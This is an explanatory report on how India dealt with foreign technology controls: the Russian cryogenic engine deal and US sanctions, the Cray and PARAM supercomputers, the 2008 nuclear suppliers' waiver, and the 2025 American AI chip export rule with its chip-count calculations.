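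American officials also had a recent example in mind. Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against nuclear exports, pointed out in The Washington Post (1990) that India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, used a solid-fuel rocket from the space programme as its first stage.

Indian scientists and their supporters replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that used it could not be kept fuelled and ready for weeks, and fuelling it in a crisis would take time and might warn the enemy. A group of 60 scientists, many American, noted that no country had put a hydrogen-fuelled engine in a ballistic missile, according to the India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993).

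Estimates of the fuelling time varied widely. The scientists put it at up to three months. A Russian newspaper said fuelling had to begin 90 days before launch, according to a May 1992 report from Sikh Heritage Education (1992), while The Wire Science later said it took "days". Three months cannot be the time needed to fill the tank, because launch crews load liquid hydrogen shortly before take-off, but it might describe preparing the whole rocket. The Indian side did not need the larger figure to make its case, because even a delay of several hours would be a serious drawback in a missile.

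The US Congress's technical advisers accepted part of each side's case. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) conceded that cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare and that observers disagreed about their use in weapons. But it also said that some of the technology in the transfer could certainly help a country develop long-range missiles. Frontline gives the example of learning to join the stages of a rocket. Washington worried mainly about this knowledge rather than the engines, which is why it could accept the sale of finished ones.

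Later events suggest that India's missile builders did not need the Russian technology. In April 2012 India tested the Agni-V, a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres whose stages all burn solid fuel. India had not yet successfully flown a cryogenic engine of its own.

### The claim of commercial rivalry

Many Indians believe that the United States used the missile rules to keep a competitor out of the satellite-launch business. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space team in the Washington talks, gave them good reason to when he told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States. He said Russia would also earn about $600 million from American space deals, compared with $350 million from India. The *Moscow News* blamed an American aerospace lobby that was afraid of losing jobs.

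General Dynamics' offer also looks bad, because it is hard to see why an American company could discuss selling India an engine if the technology was too dangerous for Russia to sell. The State Department admitted that an American firm had held such talks. It said the firm had decided not to continue, but did not say that the government had stopped the talks.

But Koptev was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to list its advantages. The terms Russia won also fit the theory badly. The United States agreed to let Russia launch nine geostationary satellites by 2000, at prices within 7.5 per cent of Western ones, and to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for joint work in space. Russia already had large, reliable and fairly cheap rockets. India had no rocket that could carry a two-tonne satellite to geostationary orbit, and did not fly the GSLV until 2001. If the United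 States had mainly wanted to protect its launch companies, it would probably not have let Russia into the market to keep out India, a much weaker competitor.

According to the State Department, the other members of the MTCR had also concluded that the sale broke the guidelines. Some of them had launch businesses to protect, so their agreement does not rule out a commercial motive. On this evidence, commerce was mainly how Washington persuaded Russia. Commercial interests may have made American companies welcome the sanctions more, but the missile rules and the 1990 law are enough to explain why the sanctions were imposed.

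### Seven engines without the know-how

India kept the contract on revised terms. Glavkosmos would supply four finished stages instead of two, along with two mock-ups for ground tests, and ISRO could buy three more stages at $3 million each. The price stayed at 2.35 billion rupees, even though the contract no longer included the technology. An American official had estimated in 1993 that the engines alone might sell for $2 million or $3 million apiece, so India seems to have kept paying for know-how it would no longer receive. A year later the two sides rewrote the contract in dollars, and the cost in rupees, including the three extra stages, nearly doubled.

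Frontline could not establish why ISRO agreed, but it heard that the government wanted to avoid cancelling the deal entirely because Russia was India's main arms supplier.

Some knowledge may have reached India anyway. An ISRO scientist claimed in September 1993 that the agency had already received drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Some American officials privately made a similar charge, though Lynn Davis, who had led the American negotiators, denied it. Drawings alone would not have been enough. Prasad and colleagues report that Indian engineers took a long time to master vacuum brazing, a way of joining metal parts in an airless furnace, which they used to make the engine's thrust chamber.

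### The case against Nambi Narayanan

In late 1994 police in the southern state of Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, the scientist in charge of ISRO's cryogenic project, on suspicion of espionage. They had earlier arrested Mariam Rasheeda, a woman from the Maldives, for allegedly obtaining drawings of ISRO's rocket engines. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal detective agency, took over the case that December. In April 1996 it reported that it had found no evidence and that the case was false, and a court cleared all the accused in May, according to a timeline from Onmanorama (2018). Kerala's government tried to start another investigation, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 1998.

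Twenty years later the same court called the state police's prosecution malicious, as SCC Online reported. It awarded Narayanan 5 million rupees and set up a committee under a retired judge to examine what the police had done, according to The Quint.

In one popular version, the case was part of an American plan to sabotage the Indian engine. Russia had withdrawn the technology more than a year before the arrests, so the order of events does not support the strongest form of that story. In 2024 the CBI charged five former police officers, alleging that one of them had invented the spy ring to justify illegally detaining a Maldivian woman who had rejected his advances, according to The Indian Express' *ISRO espionage case outcome of woman spurning advances of Kerala cop* (2024). The court has yet to test this account, which does not require any foreign involvement.

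The arrest may still have slowed the engine's development, because it removed the project's leader in the same year the government approved the work. Nobody has shown how much time ISRO lost.

### How late was the Indian engine?

In 1994 a minister told parliament that the government had approved 3.35 billion rupees (about $108 million) for an Indian cryogenic stage, which ISRO would test by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. Meanwhile, the GSLV would fly on Russian engines.

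India first flew one of the Russian engines in April 2001, but it underperformed and left the satellite in too low an orbit. ISRO used six of the seven Russian stages between then and 2010. Frontline counts only two of those launches as successes, and blames two of the failures on the Russian stage and two on Indian booster motors. Prasad and colleagues count only two failures, in 2006 and December 2010, which cost ISRO 2.56 billion and 2.25 billion rupees.

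The Indian engine first flew in April 2010 but failed because of an ignition problem. ISRO tried again on 5 January 2014, and the engine worked. ISRO's chairman, when asked what would happen to the seventh Russian stage, suggested that it might be used for training.

| Milestone | Original date | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GSLV flight | 1995–96 | April 2001, with a Russian engine | about 5 years |
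| First flight of the Indian engine | test due by end of 1998 | April 2010, failed | about 11 years |
| First successful GSLV flight with an Indian engine | 1995–96, under the plan of November 1990 | January 2014 | about 18 years |

The last row overstates the harm from denial. The plan of November 1990 allowed only five or six years for an Indian engine, although ISRO had recently estimated about 15. A fairer comparison is with the Russian contract, which ISRO expected to yield the technology in six years, by about 1997, though that was probably also too optimistic. Even with finished engines on order, the GSLV did not fly until 2001, partly because Glavkosmos delivered late. An Indian copy of the engine would probably have come some years after that. On these assumptions, losing the technology transfer delayed an Indian engine by roughly a decade.

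ISRO's own decisions also added to the delay. If it had continued the laboratory work it began in 1986, it would have had an engine by 2001 on its own estimate of 15 years, or by 2006 at the pace of the later project, which took 20 years from approval to success in 2014. While it waited, India paid foreign companies to launch its two-tonne satellites, so it lost money and independence but still had the satellites.

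The quarrel did not end India's rocket engine trade with Russia. In December 2025 the two governments noted progress in cooperating on engine "development, production and use", according to The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025).

### Which Cray did India get?

Records from the time show that American curbs on supercomputers began at least 14 years before the nuclear tests of 1998, which Goswami presents as their cause. According to Milhollin, the United States and Japan, then the only suppliers, agreed in 1984 not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and renewed the agreement in 1986. India's purchase was an exception to that policy.

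India wanted the computer to forecast the monsoon, on which most of its farming depends. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower machines needed more than 150 hours, by which time much of the forecast would be out of date. But weapons designers need the same speed. Milhollin cited an American government estimate that developing the explosive part of a nuclear weapon took about 180 physical tests in 1955 but fewer than five with modern computing. American officials also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

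Negotiators argued for a year over how to guard the supercomputer. The United States at first wanted Americans to operate it and make surprise inspections, but India rejected both demands as infringing its sovereignty. By December 1986 Washington had reportedly dropped them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. President Ronald Reagan then approved a sale in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, published by the National Security Archive (1987). When Indian officials learned that the machine on offer was less powerful than they had requested, one complained to Reuters that the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns".

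India had asked for the XMP-24, made by Cray Research of Minnesota. In October 1987, India settled for the XMP-14, which cost $20 million. Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and an oil company in Saudi Arabia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

The first digit in the model number gives the number of processors, so India got one instead of the two it had wanted. K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, defended the purchase in parliament. He said that the processors were identical and that the XMP-14 met India's needs, although the larger model was "not considered releasable", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987). Gandhi was less satisfied in private and wrote to Reagan that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements", in a letter also held by the National Security Archive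 (1987). The two leaders agreed to consult regularly so that later sales would keep up with scientific progress, as Reagan announced in *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India* (1987).

The weather centre in New Delhi, NCMRWF, says it dedicated its Cray supercomputer on 25 March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996) reported in *Fray over Cray* that the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the terms of sale barred its use for space and nuclear research. Indian engineers who wanted to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and on missiles were turned away, which caused an outcry in the Indian press in 1992. Cray's representatives cited the same episode as proof that the safeguards worked.

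A second sale comes closer to the popular story. Around 1990 Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Milhollin objected that researchers there were studying stresses on rocket bodies, and that an inspector could hardly tell calculations for an aircraft from calculations for a missile. American officials argued about safeguards for two years without reaching a decision, which for the institute had the same effect as a refusal. India gave up in December 1992, and the computer stayed on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray used its insides to test spare parts, as Auerbach reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993). Cray could not find another buyer because the design was by then 11 years old.

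### C-DAC and the PARAM

The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, after the United States had approved the sale of the first Cray but before the weather centre had it running. The government gave C-DAC $10 million and three years to build an Indian supercomputer. Auerbach attributes the decision to India's weariness with licensing battles. This explanation fits the dates better than the popular account that India built its own machine because the United States had refused to sell it one.

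C-DAC completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. A Cray of that period relied on one or a few very fast processors, which were hard to make. The PARAM instead divided a problem among many cheap processors working at the same time. These were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos designed to be linked together and that anyone could buy. India designed the machine and its software but imported the chips. The controls covered finished supercomputers but not the parts engineers could use to build one.

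By 1993 the latest PARAM was, on paper, 28 times as powerful as the Cray that the Bangalore institute had ordered, though far weaker than the best Crays. It cost only $350,000. Auerbach lists 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Martin and Raghuram report that C-DAC had sold 30 machines by 1996, four of them abroad, which is slightly fewer foreign sales than Auerbach's list implies.

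Such comparisons use the speed a machine could reach if all its processors were busy. In practice, processors often wait for one another's results, and programmers have to rewrite their software to shorten the waits. PARAM customers had to do much of this work themselves. Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting program onto a PARAM, recalled inexact results and unstable performance. Bhasin had since joined the company that sold Crays in India. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met its targets.

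India's laboratories did not treat the PARAM as a full replacement for American supercomputers. Washington had relaxed its rules by the mid-1990s, and in 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998). The weather centre and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre were each reportedly planning to buy a newer Cray. The Bhabha centre had built its own parallel computers but wanted a Cray for high-speed work. C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, warned in 1996 that laboratories with Crays would neglect their own designs, and that the United States would then probably refuse to sell them the next model. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, the Bhabha centre could buy almost nothing from the United States.

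## How did India win the 2008 nuclear waiver, and what stayed closed?

President Bush lifted the last of the 1998 sanctions in 2001, but a 1978 American law and a 1992 Nuclear Suppliers Group condition still blocked most nuclear trade with India by requiring full-scope safeguards. Winning an exemption from both took more than three years because the US Congress, the IAEA's board and every member of the suppliers' group had to agree.

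| Date | Step | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2005 | Joint statement | President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh |
| March 2006 | Plan to separate civilian from military facilities | The two governments |
| 18 December 2006 | Hyde Act | US Congress |
| July 2007 | Text of the "123 Agreement" | The two governments |
| 1 August 2008 | Inspection agreement | The IAEA's board |
| 6 September 2008 | Waiver | All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
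| 8 October 2008 | Act approving the 123 Agreement | US Congress |

### Why Washington changed course

Bush's officials had been considering a strategic partnership with India since 2001, according to *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for Congress (Kerr, 2009). They argued that the old policy had failed and that India, which had rarely passed nuclear technology to others, would do more against proliferation as an ally than as a target.

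Jim Leach, a member of the House of Representatives, suggested that the United States could support a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council instead of starting the partnership with reactors. But Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told senators that India had made nuclear cooperation "the central issue" in the new relationship.

Energy was the public justification, but nuclear power still supplied very little of India's electricity. China, which the joint statement does not mention, may have mattered more. In the title of her November 2005 statement to a House committee, Francine Frankel asked whether India could be "A Hedge Against a Rising China?"

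Washington also wanted India's help over Iran. In September 2005 India voted with the United States at the IAEA to find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, which caused an outcry in India. The following January the American ambassador, David Mulford, said publicly that Congress would reject the nuclear deal unless India supported Washington on Iran again. India did so in February. Indian officials defended the first vote on other grounds, but Mulford's remark made it hard for them to present the second as a free choice.

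### What each side promised

In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush undertook to seek changes in American law and to work with allies to adjust the international rules. In return, Singh said that India would:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing
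- work towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs
- refuse to pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it
- bring its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR.

Most of these promises required little change from India. Its embassy described all of them except the commitment on inspections as existing policy. According to the Arms Control Association, Singh also assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme.

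India's main concession was the separation plan. Six of its 22 power reactors were already due for inspection, and India agreed to add eight more by 2014. It kept the other eight closed to inspectors, along with its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing plants and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume.

Use did not strictly determine which facilities India listed as civilian. India left some off the list because they stood inside a larger military site, even if they did no military work themselves. Some reactors on the military side would also continue to supply the public grid. India alone would decide whether future reactors were civilian. Kerr notes that until then only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had been as free to choose what inspectors saw.

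### One agreement, two readings

The U.S. Congress set its terms in the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*. The president could exempt India from full-scope safeguards after certifying that seven conditions had been met, including permanent inspection of India's civilian facilities and a consensus among the nuclear suppliers. The exemption would end if India tested another nuclear device. Congress also made it American policy to discourage other countries from selling to India if the United States stopped.

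The 123 Agreement is named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs nuclear cooperation. India's negotiators wanted protection against another Tarapur, and the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) includes unusually detailed assurances on fuel. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors". If supplies stopped, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. India accepted permanent inspection of its civilian facilities but kept a right to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel ran out.

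The agreement does not mention nuclear tests. Either country can end it with a year's notice, after considering whether the other country acted out of "serious concern about a changed security environment". India could cite that phrase to defend a test that followed one by Pakistan or China. The United States could still end the agreement and ask for its equipment and fuel back, but it would have to pay their market value and the cost of removing them.

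The two governments described these terms differently at home. Shyam Saran, then the Indian prime minister's envoy, said India could stockpile enough fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. A spokesperson for the ruling Congress party suggested that the reserve would keep them running even if other countries cut off supplies after an Indian nuclear test. Bush told the US Congress that the fuel assurances were "political commitments" and not legally binding. The State Department said they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, and would lapse if the United States ended the agreement over a test.

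India's contracts before 1974 also did not mention nuclear explosions. This time both governments knew about the omission, and it helped each of them defend the deal to its own legislature. But if India tests again, it will probably have the same argument with its suppliers.

### The fight in New Delhi

Singh's coalition government depended on the votes of the Left Front, a group of communist and other left-wing parties. The Left Front argued that the agreement would compromise India's sovereignty by drawing it into a strategic alliance with Washington. An Indian government can make an international agreement without parliament's approval, but the Left Front could bring down the government.

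Four left-wing parties that supported the government threatened to withdraw their support, and so delayed talks with the IAEA until November 2007. They then let the talks begin on condition that a joint committee see the result before it went to the IAEA's board. The government never showed the committee the text. In July 2008 Prime Minister Singh announced that India would approach the board, and the four parties withdrew their support. The government narrowly survived a confidence vote on 22 July.

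The Bharatiya Janata Party, then the main opposition, had ordered the 1998 tests when it was in government, but it also opposed the deal and said it would try to renegotiate it. The dispute did Singh no lasting electoral harm, and his coalition emerged from the 2009 election stronger.

The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008, although Pakistan and several board members had voiced strong reservations. The agreement's preamble repeated India's right to "corrective measures". The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Anil Kakodkar, described these only as "unspecified sovereign actions", so critics feared that India might withdraw reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, replied that the specific clauses on termination overrode the preamble.

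### Three days in Vienna

Any member of the suppliers' group could have stopped the waiver. When the group first discussed the American draft in August 2008, members proposed about 50 amendments. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted to end trade if India tested again and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India demanded a "clean" exemption with neither condition, as the Arms Control Association reported.

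India was not a member and had no seat at the second meeting, on 4–6 September. Varadarajan (2008) reported that American diplomats passed India each draft passage to accept, change or reject. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls to allied governments in two days, according to *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest in public. Lewis (2008), an arms control specialist, wrote that China apparently worked against the waiver behind the scenes until Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao.

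Several governments said that a statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had helped persuade them to accept the waiver. Mukherjee reaffirmed the halt to nuclear testing but promised nothing new. A day earlier, a Congress party spokesman had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its interests required it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear goods "for peaceful purposes and for use in IAEA-safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". It lists the halt to testing among the Indian commitments on which the decision is based, but it does not say that a test would end trade. The group will meet if a member believes that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations".

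After such a meeting, the group could order a collective cut-off only by consensus. This rule had made the waiver hard for India to win, and it would also make the waiver hard to revoke. Individual members could still stop their own sales. According to Kimball (2008), in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"*, New Zealand declared that a nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan called an end to trade "the logical consequence" of a test.

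Disarmament Diplomacy recorded that Singh welcomed the decision as the end of "the technology denial regime". The US Congress approved the 123 Agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The agreement took effect on 6 December 2008.

### Did the exception weaken the rules?

Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Other countries had given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received access to nuclear trade in return. India now had most of the same access while keeping its weapons, making more material for them and staying out of the test ban treaty. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed the condition that the suppliers were waiving in both 1995 and 2000.

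Kimball also argued that imported fuel would help India make bombs. Indian reactors needed about 430 tons of uranium a year to run at 80 per cent of capacity, but India was producing only about 300, according to NTI, an American non-profit. For each ton that India imported for its civilian reactors, it could save a ton of its own for weapons. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, had recommended that India classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on foreign uranium and keep its own for weapons.

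American officials replied that India already had enough uranium to enlarge its arsenal, and that they had no evidence it planned to use more. Kerr was not convinced, because India did not have enough for both its weapons and its planned power stations. Mason Willrich had already pointed out in a 1969 history that India could import fuel under inspection and save its own uranium for weapons. The treaty's negotiators had accepted that risk. The suppliers closed the gap only in 1992, and the waiver reopened it for India.

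Defenders of the deal also argued that the old rule had not stopped India from building nuclear weapons, and that India would not give them up to join the treaty. The waiver at least brought inspectors into eight more reactors. The Bush administration called India's record on exports "exceptional", and Kerr largely agreed that India had shown restraint. But there were lapses. In 1989 India sent Iran 60 tons of a chemical that can be used to make mustard gas. In 2006 the analyst David Albright reported that Indian agencies had shown potential suppliers blueprints related to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

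The critics were right that India gave up little that would limit its arsenal, and that the waiver rewarded it for waiting. They also feared that other countries would demand the same treatment. Pakistan expressed interest in July 2008, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group has not granted a second waiver. China has since sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. India's waiver may have made other suppliers less willing to object, but China and Pakistan were nuclear partners before 2008.

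### What stayed closed

The waiver let each supplier decide whether to sell India enrichment and reprocessing technology, subject to the group's general call for restraint. In June 2011, at a meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, the group tightened those terms. Under the new terms, India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament, members should authorise such sales only if the buyer meets several criteria, including membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

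Many Indians saw this as a broken promise. Varadarajan (2011), in *NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver*, wrote that the new guidelines would "effectively nullify" the waiver for this technology. The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver* argued that the treaty condition could only be aimed at India, the only country outside the treaty to which members could sell any nuclear material. It traced the change to a promise Rice made to Howard Berman, an influential member of the House. Berman said in September 2008 that he had supported the deal partly because Rice promised to seek a ban on such sales to countries outside the treaty.

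Concern about India explains only part of the change. The group had been discussing tighter rules for almost a decade, according to *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012), and France had proposed criteria in 2004, before the American deal with India.

The practical loss was also small. The new rules did not apply to reactors or uranium fuel, as Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted. India already had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the Hyde Act had ruled out almost all American sales of that technology. Balachandran (2011), in *India, ENR and NSG*, concluded that the change should have no effect on India's civilian programme. But it showed that the group could, without India's consent, narrow the access it had granted three years earlier.

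India also faced limits on reprocessing used American fuel. Under a 2010 arrangement, it could reprocess this fuel only in two new plants built for the purpose and open to inspectors, and the United States kept the right to suspend its consent. Chellaney (2010), a critic of the deal, pointed out in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that India would have to wait years for the first plant.

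Membership would give India a veto over further changes of this kind. The waiver only entitles India to be consulted by the group's chair, though India has promised to follow the group's guidelines. Balachandran advised against joining unless the group lifted the 2011 restriction, but India applied in 2016 anyway. China has blocked the application. It wants the group to agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty before admitting any of them, and such criteria would also give Pakistan a route to membership. China reportedly took a similar position on the waiver as early as 2006, ten years before India applied.

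### Three other groups and the American lists

India did join the other three groups: the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to none of them, so it could not block India's entry. None of the three requires members to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States sanctioned ISRO under the MTCR's rules in 1992, and India promised in 2005 to follow those rules, before it joined. Membership gave India a say in changing the rules but no right to buy anything.

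The American government eased its own controls separately. In 2018 the Commerce Department gave India a trade status that it otherwise reserved mainly for close allies, which lets companies export many controlled goods to India without an individual licence. In January 2025, more than 16 years after the nuclear waiver, it took the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and Indian Rare Earths off the Entity List.

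Some barriers remained after these changes. In a 2023 joint statement with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, President Joe Biden promised to work with Congress to ease exports of high-performance computing technology to India. The Wire, an Indian news site, took this as an admission that India might struggle to obtain the technology it had just been promised. It added that American controls had frustrated even Britain and Australia. Bhandari puts American exports to India under licence exceptions at less than $250 million a year.

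### Fuel and reactors since the waiver

The waiver quickly gave India access to fuel. In December 2008 the French company AREVA agreed to supply 300 metric tons of uranium, enough, by NTI's figures, to cover the shortfall for more than two years. Russia delivered its first batch in April 2009, and India also reached agreements with Kazakhstan, Namibia and Mongolia. In December 2009 Russia agreed to keep supplying fuel even if its nuclear agreement with India ended, a much firmer assurance than Washington had given.

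Foreign reactors have been slower to follow. In September 2008 India told the United States that it intended to set aside at least two sites for American reactors with a combined capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. No American company has built one since. France signed an agreement in 2008 and discussed supplying up to six reactors, but at the end of 2025 Russia was the only foreign supplier with new reactors under construction in India.

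One of the main obstacles was a 2010 Indian law that gave plant operators a right to recover damages from suppliers after some accidents, a risk that American companies did not want to take. In December 2025 parliament replaced it with a law that reduces suppliers' risk and lets private companies run nuclear plants. The price of imported reactors had also been an issue from the start. India's foreign secretary wrote in 2008 that any contract would have to produce electricity at a "viable tariff".

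### India as a controller of exports

India also restricts what its own companies can sell. Its control list, SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies), covers nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use items, including software. India keeps the list in line with those of the international groups, as it agreed to do in the 2005 bargain. These controls have become more important as India's arms exports have grown to about $2.4 billion a year.

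India does not accept controls that the United States imposes outside those groups. It has not joined the American-led coalition of 39 countries that restricts military goods for Russia. Bhandari writes that New Delhi also has a commercial reason to prefer rules that name no country, because Indian companies would lose large markets in Russia and Iran by following American policy. When Washington sanctioned Indian companies over exports to Russia, New Delhi held that they had broken neither Indian law nor any international group's rules.

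This position has caused friction with Washington. Bhandari (2023), in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*, reported concerns that Russian buyers were obtaining advanced chips through India. India's exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia also rose about 500-fold between 2022–23 and 2023–24, according to Indian trade figures, though some of these tools may have been made elsewhere and passed through India. In March 2023, India and the United States announced a Strategic Trade Dialogue to discuss such problems.

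India's stance is consistent with the bargain it made, since it promised to follow the groups' rules, not those of the United States. But the 2008 waiver set aside parts of the suppliers' guidelines for India alone, and India accepted this exception after objecting for decades to a system that divided countries into classes. Other countries still face the restrictions India once faced. Pakistan and Israel, for example, must accept full-scope safeguards before a member of the suppliers' group can sell them a new reactor.

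## How have American controls on AI chips treated India?

The United States began restricting AI chips because of China, and for more than two years its controls barely affected India. In January 2025 a new rule put India in a middle tier of countries and limited the chips it could buy. The American government dropped that rule before anyone had to comply. As of December 2026, an ordinary Indian company can buy the most advanced American chips without an export licence.

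### Outside the early controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to many other countries, covering three of its export-control groups: countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise missile concerns, and countries under an American arms embargo. India was in none of these groups, and its 2018 trade status also placed it in a group of close partners that the chip controls expressly exempted.

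Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement, introduced in 2023, based on where the buyer has its headquarters. A Chinese company's Indian subsidiary therefore needed a licence for chips that an Indian company could order without one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the full text under the title *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three tiers of countries.

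The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen other countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could import chips almost freely for use within the tier. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would presumptively deny licences for exports to them. All other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS would normally approve licences up to a fixed limit for each country.

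*The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that India shared the middle tier with Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states, which are American allies in NATO, were also in that tier. The rule therefore did not single India out, but it made India's 2018 status useless for buying AI chips, because BIS had replaced the old country groups with a new list. CSIS suggests that India's history of nonalignment counted against it. The rule set no criteria for joining the top tier, and CSIS urged Washington to write some.

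Washington wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to have companies train the most capable models in countries it trusted. Neither aim had much to do with India's nuclear record. The rule placed a new restriction on India in the same week that Washington removed three Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List, which lifted some of the oldest American restrictions on the country.

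### Converting the limits into chips

BIS did not count chips, because a new chip can do several times as much work as an old one. It used a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an engineer takes the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies that by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia and widely used for AI when the rule came out, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

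1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP

With 16-bit numbers the H100 does half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same.

The smallest allowance, set out in BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), let a buyer outside the bottom tier receive 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. Subsidiaries of one parent company had to share the allowance.

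Buyers needed a licence for larger orders, and BIS would count those chips against the country's cap of 790 million TPP. That is about 49,900 H100s, usually rounded to 50,000. The cap was a total for 2025 through 2027. BIS could double the cap if India gave the United States suitable assurances. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licences.

| Allowance for India | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
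|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national operator, by end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national operator, by end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One national operator, by end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

CSIS warned that the cap would shrink as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its later GB300s. This is slightly misleading, because the smaller number of new chips would do the same amount of work. India would still have fallen further behind companies in the top tier each year, because they could keep adding chips without limit.

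### Why the cap was not a ceiling

The last three rows of the table cover data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. Their chips did not count towards the country cap, so India as a whole could have had far more than 50,000.

A "national" operator could come from India or any other country outside the bottom tier. It needed a separate approval, with its own allowance, for each country in which it wanted to build. A "universal" operator had to have its headquarters in the United States or another top-tier country. With one approval, it could build almost anywhere, provided it put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier and no more than a quarter in all such countries combined. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

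Suppose that India had used its whole cap by the end of 2027. Suppose also that ten unrelated Indian companies had each bought the maximum in small orders for three years, that one Indian company had become a national operator, and that one American cloud company with a million H100s worldwide had put 7 per cent of them in India. The total would be:

- 50,000 under the country cap
- 51,000 in small orders
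- 320,000 for the national operator
- 70,000 for the American company.

That makes about 490,000 H100s, nearly ten times the cap. A second national operator could have added another 320,000.

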